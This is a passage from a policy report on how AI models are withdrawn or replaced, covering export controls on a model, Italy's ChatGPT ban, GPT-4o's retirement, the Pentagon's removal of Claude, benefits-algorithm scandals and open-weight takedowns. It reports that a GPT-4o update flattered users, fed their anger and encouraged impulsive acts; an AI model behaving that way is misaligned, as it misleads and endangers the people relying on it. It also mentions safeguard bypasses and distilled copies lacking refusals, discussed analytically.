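Anthropic also took on obligations when Fable 5 returned. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, it agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to look for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models and a share of its computing power for their tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses.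 The scale would rate how much a bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The bypass that Amazon found would probably score low on these criteria, at least by Anthropic's account of it.

If the order was a mistake, lifting it did not reverse all its effects. Nolan quotes French politicians who took the order as proof that a country relying on foreign AI can lose it overnight, and who called for Europe to control its own AI. A developer's home government can switch off a hosted model worldwide, and foreign customers now know that it may do so without warning.

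### Blocking one country

Other governments can usually get only a local block. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT and refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March. It restored access on April 28, after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of one's data, and a question about the user's age.

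An internet address shows where a connection comes from, which is not always where the person is. A virtual private network (VPN) can pass traffic through a computer in another country, so a user in Italy can appear to be in Switzerland. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used a weighted mix of other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Google searches for ways around the block rose significantly relative to that estimate, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

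Italy's block covered only ChatGPT, so Italians could still use OpenAI's models without a VPN. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available, and a developer put up a site called PizzaGPT that passed questions to OpenAI through its API.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured how the ban affected programmers' output. They collected hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with people in other European countries before and after the ban. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this to people losing time finding a way around the block and then going back to work.

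*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same researchers, casts doubt on the 50% figure. It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured both the quantity and quality of their code. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was much worse at programming in early 2023 than today's models are, so beginners may have been wasting time on its mistakes. A similar ban now would probably have a larger and more consistent effect.

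Investors seem to have expected more serious consequences. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied the ban's effect on Italian shares and found that companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than less exposed ones. That is a large gap for losing one chatbot for four weeks. Some of it may reflect a fear that Italy would restrict AI for much longer, and some may be chance, since few Italian companies are listed.

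People in Italy who badly needed ChatGPT could still reach it through a VPN, which left the block incomplete but also made it less disruptive. The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it treated personal data, and losing ordinary Italian customers was enough to get several changes within a month. If ChatGPT had been dangerous to people other than its users, letting anyone with a VPN keep using it would have defeated the purpose of the block.

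### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI once had to undo a faulty update to its GPT-4o model, and later tried twice to retire the model altogether. The update was easy to remove. OpenAI had finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, when GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fed people's anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had released the update after automated tests and a small trial went well, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

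By Sunday, two days after the release, the company had decided the update was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which it did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The whole episode lasted about four days. Hardly anyone lost anything by the reversal, since people got back the chatbot they had been using the week before.

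Restoring an earlier version is probably the best correction a hosted model allows, but that version must be safe and still work. This doesn't help when the harm comes from something every version does. OpenAI also could not take back the advice that people had received, and perhaps followed, in the four days before it removed the update.

Retiring GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they had come to treat the model as a friend or a source of emotional support. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers.

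OpenAI tried again the next year. It gave two weeks' notice and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that could still mean several hundred thousand people. They protested again, but this time OpenAI did not restore the model. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o's agreeable answers had contributed to suicides. GPT-4o remained available through the API, so anyone able to write a simple program could still use it.

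No authority had ordered OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, and a company with paying customers has more reason to give in to protests than a regulator does. Still, a regulator who withdrew a chatbot that people were attached to could expect the same letters and petitions, including some from the people the withdrawal was meant to protect. The six months between OpenAI's two attempts to retire the model gave most users time to move to newer ones. A similar delay might be worthwhile for a harm that builds up slowly, but it would be too long for an urgent one.

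### What stays behind

Even if a developer blocks every request to a model, people keep the answers they already received. Code the model wrote still runs in other companies' products, and its text remains on websites and in reports. If someone used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software, that person still knows about the flaw after the model goes offline, and the bank has to fix it.

An investigator could use the developer's records to find out who had obtained something dangerous and warn the likely victims. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses and misuse. But 30 days is short. If Anthropic had deleted the records on schedule, those from launch day would have been gone by July 9, little more than a week after the government lifted its order. A regulator who orders a shutdown should probably order the developer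 to preserve its records at the same time.

A model's abilities can also survive in other models. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the strong model's weights. DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a demanding American mathematics contest. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained by trial and error as it largely had R1, solved 47%.

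DeepSeek was copying its own model, but others copy models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. These figures come from the injured party, though Anthropic was in a good position to count traffic on its own servers. Blocking accounts does little to stop a determined organisation. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those it lost.

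Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting outputs, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. Anyone who moved that quickly could have collected many outputs from Fable 5 during its three days on the market, though the short period would have limited the amount. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

Distillation copies only part of what a model can do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the new models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. They picked up its style more than its knowledge. DeepSeek got much better results by training a base model that was already capable on worked solutions that set out the reasoning. Developers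 of hosted models now often hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary, partly to make copying harder.

For a regulator, a model distilled from a hosted one is worse than a saved answer because it can keep producing new answers. It may belong to a company in another country, which may publish its weights. It may also lack the original's safeguards, since people who copy a model's abilities need not copy its refusals. An order to the original developer does not affect the distilled model, and proving where that model came from would be difficult without the copier's training records.

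Theft of the weights would do even more damage, because the thief gets the whole model. In January 2024 a model nicknamed "Miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of Mistral's models, leaked by an employee of an early customer to which Mistral had supplied the weights. The risk of such leaks is one reason O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to be careful about which partners get the weights. Outsiders can also break in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues (2024), lists 38 ways of attacking a developer to steal them. After a theft, the developer can no more cut off access to the stolen copy than to an open-weight model, and it may not know that the copy exists.

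Users can also switch to a competitor. In Anthropic's tests, models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's report, and the order covered neither of these two. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a close rival to Fable 5, eight days after Fable 5 returned. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from Sol, and perhaps from Moonshot's Kimi 3, with forcing Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions instead of charging for it separately, as planned.

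Shutting down one company's model therefore removes only the danger that the next best model does not also pose. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market raised the same national security concern, because none was as capable as Mythos. Anthropic replied that the reported bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Both statements could be true, in which case the government shut down a model well ahead of its rivals because of something the rivals could also do.

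## What happens when the model is built into other systems?

Someone who only chats with a hosted model can switch to a competitor's within minutes. An organisation that has built the model into its work first has to change its own software and probably retrain some staff, which accounts for much of the difficulty of reversing such a deployment.

### How dependence builds up

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort incoming claims. Its engineers write prompts, the instructions sent to the model with each claim, and adjust them until the answers are good enough. They also test the model on old claims with known outcomes. By the end, the prompts are tailored to that model. Another model may follow the same wording more literally or format its answers differently, so after a switch the engineers would have to rerun all the tests and rewrite any prompts that failed.

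The engineers then connect the model to customer records and other programs, so that it can look up a policy or ask a customer for a missing document. Each connection needs its own permissions and an agreed data format. Employees build workflows, or chains of automated steps, that depend on the model's answers. A regulator or security team may have to certify the whole system, and if the certification covers only a specific model, replacing that model may mean repeating the process. By now the insurer may also have signed a multi-year contract and promised its own customers faster decisions.

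The staff change as well. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worries that in the weeks after a switch, people who have learned to catch one model's mistakes may keep looking for them while the new model makes different ones. Once the employees who used to sort claims by hand have retired or taken other jobs, and the insurer has stopped paying for its old sorting software, switching off the model no longer takes the company back to where it started.

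The insurer may not know everywhere it uses the model. The supplier of its call-centre software may have built the model into the software, or bought a component that contains it.

If a regulator acts against the model, the insurer can replace it with another model or give the sorting of claims to people or simpler software. Switching models is usually easier, but it helps only if the fault lay in that particular model. If the harm came from letting any software reject claims without a proper check, a new model will probably cause the same harm.

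### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US Defense Department spent much of 2026 replacing Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Court records and leaked memos describe the process in unusual detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. It was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), and the military used AI tools for work ranging from analysing intelligence to planning operations.

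Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for anything lawful. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. The Pentagon had not found that Claude was doing harm. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the government's concession that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

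Removing Claude would have involved much the same engineering if the Pentagon had been responding to real harm, but it might have happened faster. Air Force Times' sources said the military was still using Claude after the blacklisting and had used it to support operations in the conflict with Iran. A regulator who thought a model was dangerous would find it hard to justify months of continued use.

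Anthropic could not have ended this use itself, because the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems ran on machines that Anthropic did not control. It later shut down Fable 5 for the public within hours, but the parties did not dispute that it was unable to access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. Each part of the department therefore had to find Claude on its own systems and remove it.

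Hegseth allowed six months, which would have ended on August 27. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a limit of 180 days, which would have ended on September 2. On April 2 she reissued the memo almost unchanged, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The California court had temporarily blocked one version of that designation by then, so the Pentagon may have wanted an order that didn't depend on the designation.

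The orders also passed slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version on May 21, seven weeks after Davies's second memo, although it was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on July 9, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove the products by September 1.

The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyberwarfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The memo reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters'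 *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

Contractors had to remove Claude too, but only from their work for the department. Hegseth had first announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later dropped this wider ban. Even the narrower rule was hard to follow. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often buy and build on one another's products, so a contractor might not know which of its programs relied on Claude, and just making an accurate list could be complex.

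### What the Pentagon had to rebuild

Palantir's Maven Smart System gives military users intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets. Two people familiar with the matter said it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

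Switching to a new model did not automatically restore what users lost. Developers complained to Air Force Times that they would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. An official said some people were doing the same kind of search by hand in Excel. Others put off the removal because they were still building workflows with Claude or because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

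The move went faster than that. In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

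The whole removal took a little over seven months. The Pentagon had some advantages that a hospital or bank would lack. It could prioritize its own security approvals, and within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. Kahn also describes the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting freely. If Claude had been carrying out long tasks by itself, the Pentagon would probably have had more to rebuild.

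It is hard to tell how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, but he had a dispute to justify. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official mostly attributed the difference to features that the military's general AI platform lacks, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

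It is also uncertain whether every Anthropic model has been removed. Michael's 90% figure referred to classified systems, not the contractors' own systems. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model in April, around the time Davies restarted the clock. It is unclear whether that use ended in the autumn or continued under an exemption.

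### Putting Claude back

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the California court set aside the designation under the older law, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that a broader law from 2018 allowed the exclusion. The majority held that a company can pose a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department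 of War*.

The majority also considered whether the Pentagon should have tried something milder, but accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" because the alternative was a slow and expensive inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. Hidden dependence on a model makes it harder to remove, but here it also became a legal argument for removing the model everywhere at once.

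Even if Anthropic wins completely in court, the Pentagon might not return to Claude. The California court stressed that the Pentagon can choose its AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts. Some contractors had considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. But Maven's users have now spent months with other models, and going back would mean repeating much of the work of switching. Fable 5's users, by contrast, got their model back within three weeks.

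### When replacement is quick

Some federal agencies dropped Claude almost at once. On the day of Trump's announcement, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Within a week, the models were no longer available at the Treasury. Trump gave most agencies no time to prepare but allowed the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in its military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

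The civilian agencies probably moved so fast because most of their staff used Claude as a separate tool. But an agency can remove a tool quickly and still take longer to replace it. The health department announced that it would disable Claude and told employees to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives, so it would find out what it had lost only after making the decision.

Common technical standards make it much easier to replace a model. Many AI companies and hosting services accept requests in the same format, so an engineer can sometimes change models by editing an address and a name in the settings. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple, but that everything around them, including the security reviews, was slow. Even if the new model accepts the same requests, its answers may break the next step of a workflow.

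An organisation can prepare for this by running the same work on two suppliers' models and keeping its tests up to date for both. Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. It now uses several. Having several suppliers protects an organisation if it loses one of them, but not if all their models share a fault.

### Would removing Chinese models take years?

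Many American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, effective and easy to customise. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. Their examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

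For a single company, "years" looks too pessimistic. The Pentagon, an enormous organisation with unusually strict security reviews, took just over seven months to replace a model it depended on heavily. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent used 13 models and relied a lot on one of them, Alibaba's Qwen. A company that already divides its work this way has much of the software it needs to move tasks between models.

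Customised models are harder to replace. Cursor's maker acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. To replace Kimi, the company would have to repeat its own training on a different base model and check that the result was as good. It would still have its training data and methods, so the second attempt should go faster, though the computing power could cost as much as before.

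The chairs' warning is more plausible for the economy as a whole. The government would first have to find every company that uses a Chinese model, including those that don't know they do. The Pentagon could give orders to its own units and threaten to end its contractors' contracts, yet one Air Force laboratory still took more than four months after Hegseth's announcement to send out the July notice. No agency has such authority over every American business. A ban that covered only federal contractors would be easier to enforce, but the experience with Claude suggests that even they would struggle to list the models their suppliers use.

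### Ending an automated system

In all these cases, the work stays automated after the old model is removed. Some public bodies have instead stopped automating a task, or at least abandoned one way of automating it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, identifies 61 systems that public bodies paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, including systems for detecting benefits fraud, predicting crime and assessing risks to children.

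In about half of the cases, the agency itself doubted whether the system worked. Criticism from campaigners or the press was also common, and legal action played a part in roughly a third. Many systems ended for several reasons at once. A regulator's order was therefore only one way for a system to end, and an agency that already doubts its software may need little persuading to stop using it.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. Typically, people discovered the problem, worked out its cause and publicised it. They then argued with the organisation until it decided to abandon the system and took it out of use. The process often moved back and forth between these stages. Legal powers could shorten the argument, but they would help less in the early stages, when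 outsiders may not know that an algorithm exists.

Both studies covered systems that were ended, so they can't show how many harmful ones are still running. The systems also varied greatly in size. An agency can easily cancel a small trial, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from that about how hard it is to withdraw software that has handled every claim for a decade.

### Repairing the decisions

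A government can usually stop an automated system quickly once it decides to, but the decisions the system has already influenced remain in force until someone reopens them. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have all had to reopen such decisions on a large scale.

| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Simple arithmetic on matched records; not AI | Mostly fixed rules, often with no human check | A self-learning risk model, which was AI, alongside decisions by officials |
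| People affected | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | About 40,000 falsely accused of fraud | Roughly 40,000 parents with recognised claims |
| End of the harmful practice | 2019 | 2015 | 2019 |
| Main payments | About A$750 million in refunds, A$112 million in compensation, and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent, besides €887 million in debts taken over or cancelled by early 2024 |
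| Time from the end of the practice to redress | Almost six years to the latest settlement | Seven years to the settlement | Unfinished after six years |

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result did not match what the person had reported for each fortnight, the government demanded an explanation and could claim a debt if it received none. The method went wrong for anyone with irregular work. A student who earned a year's income in the summer and claimed benefits in the winter would appear to have worked all year.

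The scheme began in earnest in 2016, and critics soon pointed out the flaw. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and about a week later it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. The government had resisted for more than three years, but ending the practice took days. In May 2020 it promised to refund the money, and it settled a class action later that year. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "crude and cruel". Its findings helped victims seek more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

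The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling the state's unemployment benefits in 2013. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, sent out questionnaires, and could find a person guilty of fraud if the answers were missing or unsatisfactory. Many people never saw the questions. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone and reversed 93% of them.

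Michigan stopped letting MiDAS make these findings by itself in 2015 but kept using the software to process claims for years. This was a sensible way to stop the harm without replacing everything at once, but it did nothing for the people the state had already accused. They filed a class action in 2015, and the state fought it up to Michigan's Supreme Court before agreeing in October 2022 to pay $20 million. That would average $500 each for 40,000 people, although only a smaller group could claim.

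The Dutch case involved AI more directly. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that the tax office used from 2013 to give benefit applications a risk score. The model learned which features to look for from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and one of those features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official examined the applications with the highest scores but wasn't told what had made them suspicious. Benefits had been wrongly stopped since 2004, so the model can't have caused the cases before 2013.

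The Dutch state pays at least €30,000 to each parent whose claim it recognises. For 40,000 parents, the total is €1.2 billion before any payment for greater losses. The lump sum was meant to get money to people quickly, but working out what a family lost through years of debt still requires an individual assessment, so the recovery may continue for another decade or more.

Robodebt's refunds came sooner partly because the error was simple. The government could search its records for debts based on averaged income and repay the money without asking each person what had happened. The Dutch tax office could not undo its decisions with a formula, because a risk score, an official's judgement and a very strict law had all contributed to them.

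Language models could make this kind of repair even harder. They can give different answers to the same question, and a supplier may have retired the version that an agency used. Unless the agency stored each prompt and answer and recorded what its staff did next, a reviewer may not be able to tell which decisions the model influenced.

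## Can an open-weight release be taken back?

Even some companies that publish weights accept that they cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors included staff of Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once released. A regulator may still be able to reduce how much people use the model without recovering every copy. How far it succeeds depends on where the copies have gone and how hard the model is to run.

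### How the copies spread

The best time to stop an open-weight release is before the weights are public. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot put the model on its API on October 23, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Until then it was an ordinary hosted model, and the Chinese government could have kept it that way by ordering Moonshot not to publish the weights. A foreign regulator could at least have warned Moonshot about the possible consequences of publishing them.

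Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, where either the developer or Hugging Face can remove the official download within minutes if an authority intervenes. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and there is rarely a list of who downloaded them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from the site. In its sample for 2025, only about 1% of downloads were of models that required users to give information about themselves first.

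Some people who download a model upload it again elsewhere. Regulators can order the operator of a website to remove its copy, but a torrent has no operator because people's computers pass the files directly to one another. The files stay available as long as somebody keeps sharing them.

Other people publish compressed versions that need less memory than the original model. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These groups use named accounts on Hugging Face, so the site could remove their versions along with the original if someone gave it a complete list.

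Derivative models take longer to appear but are harder to remove. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, 128 of which were made from somebody else's version of the model rather than directly from IBM's. If IBM deleted the original, all 146 would still work. An authority would have to approach each maker or persuade Hugging Face to remove the whole family.

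After an open-weight release, other companies start running the model for paying customers. These hosts know which models they run, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, so they can stop serving one when ordered to. A company that only rents out computers usually doesn't know what its customers run on them.

That leaves private copies, where regulators can order only the owner to act. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Compressed to four bits each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model, however, requires specialised chips that would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many people can therefore keep a copy, but few can use it without renting equipment.

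Most downloads are of much smaller models. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, few enough for a phone. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI. The cost of equipment may therefore delay most people's access to a dangerous ability by only about a year.

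### What takedowns have achieved

Meta's first LLaMA model went through most of these steps in under three weeks. Meta announced it on February 24, 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) notes that the model leaked a week later. Somebody shared the files as a torrent. Meta sent takedown notices to sites including GitHub, which removed some links, but people could still get the model from one another. By March 10 a programmer had published software for running a compressed version on a MacBook. On March 13 a Stanford group presented Alpaca, a derivative that cost them less than $600 to make. In July Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, which left it with little reason to try to remove copies of the first version.

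After Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, in August 2024, users uploaded the model again. Runway had put it on Hugging Face in October 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a dataset behind the model contained images of child sexual abuse, and urged people to stop distributing versions without added safety measures where they could. Runway did not publicly explain why it deleted the model.

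Longpre and colleagues ranked the downloads of models that had appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. Two entries that appear to be re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 2.4% and 1.1% of the total, together more than the top model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. Some of these downloads may have been automatic rather than real use. Longpre and colleagues left out older models because outdated software often downloads them automatically, but a re-upload counts as new. Even so, many users seem to have needed to do little more than change an address in their settings after the original was deleted.

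Users can also move banned models from one site to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media.

The most careful count of what survives a withdrawal concerns datasets, which people copy and modify much as they do weights. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied two image collections for training face and person recognition software. Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M from web photographs, and Duke University researchers built DukeMTMC by filming people on campus. The creators withdrew both datasets in 2019 after criticism of how they had obtained the images.

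Peng and colleagues examined about a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or something derived from it. Among those published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the sample was representative, researchers used them around 270 and 365 times that year. MS-Celeb-1M was still easy to find on two public archives. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but people kept using its images through derived datasets. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal. Of these, 116 relied on derived datasets, according to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020). Removing every copy of an original may therefore achieve little once good derivatives exist.

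These were weak takedowns, though. Microsoft told the press it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not through official channels. Many researchers may not have realised they were supposed to stop. When Microsoft closed the dataset's website, it also took down the licence that banned people from passing the data on. Universities and businesses would probably pay more attention to a public order with penalties attached. But the users who moved models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face already knew that Civitai had banned those models.

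### Measures that reach some of the use

Nobody measures the total use of open-weight models, so the table gives rough judgements of what each measure could reach.

| Measure | Use it could plausibly reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by Hugging Face and similar sites | Most new downloads by casual users; hardly any existing use | Torrents, foreign sites and copies under other names |
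| Orders to hosting companies | Most use of a very large model in the country concerned; little use of a small one | Foreign hosts and organisations with their own machines |
| Licence terms | Companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect | Anonymous users and anyone willing to ignore the terms |
| Tracing derivatives | Public models whose files someone can inspect | Private models and those available only through an API |
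| Ageing | Most ordinary use, over several years | People for whom the old model is still good enough |

A hosting site can remove only the copies and derivatives of a model that it can identify. Exact copies are easy to find because their files match the original's, but derivatives are harder because their files differ. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

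Investigators can often fill this gap by comparing the weights, since a derivative usually keeps measurable similarities to its parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests a method for telling which of two related models came first. On three families of compressed language models, the method identified the original every time and correctly ordered all 37 parent-child pairs when it could use every available reference model. With only one, it was still right at least 93% of the time. The method does not identify which two models were combined to make a blend. It also needs the models' weights, so a company could hide a derivative by offering it only through an API.

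With such tools, a regulator could give Hugging Face and the main hosts a list of a harmful model's descendants instead of a single name. For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the order to the hosts would matter most, because customers who could not afford the equipment to run it themselves would have to find a host abroad or use another model. The same order would achieve almost nothing for a model that runs on a phone, since its users don't need a host.

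The most common model licences were not designed to let developers take a model back. Laufer and colleagues found that over 60% of the licences reported on Hugging Face were permissive, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Apache 2.0 describes the rights it grants as irrevocable. Laufer and colleagues also found that modified models often have looser licences than the originals, sometimes in breach of the original's terms. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories offering models trained on the MS-Celeb-1M dataset, only three of which kept the dataset's limit to non-commercial research.

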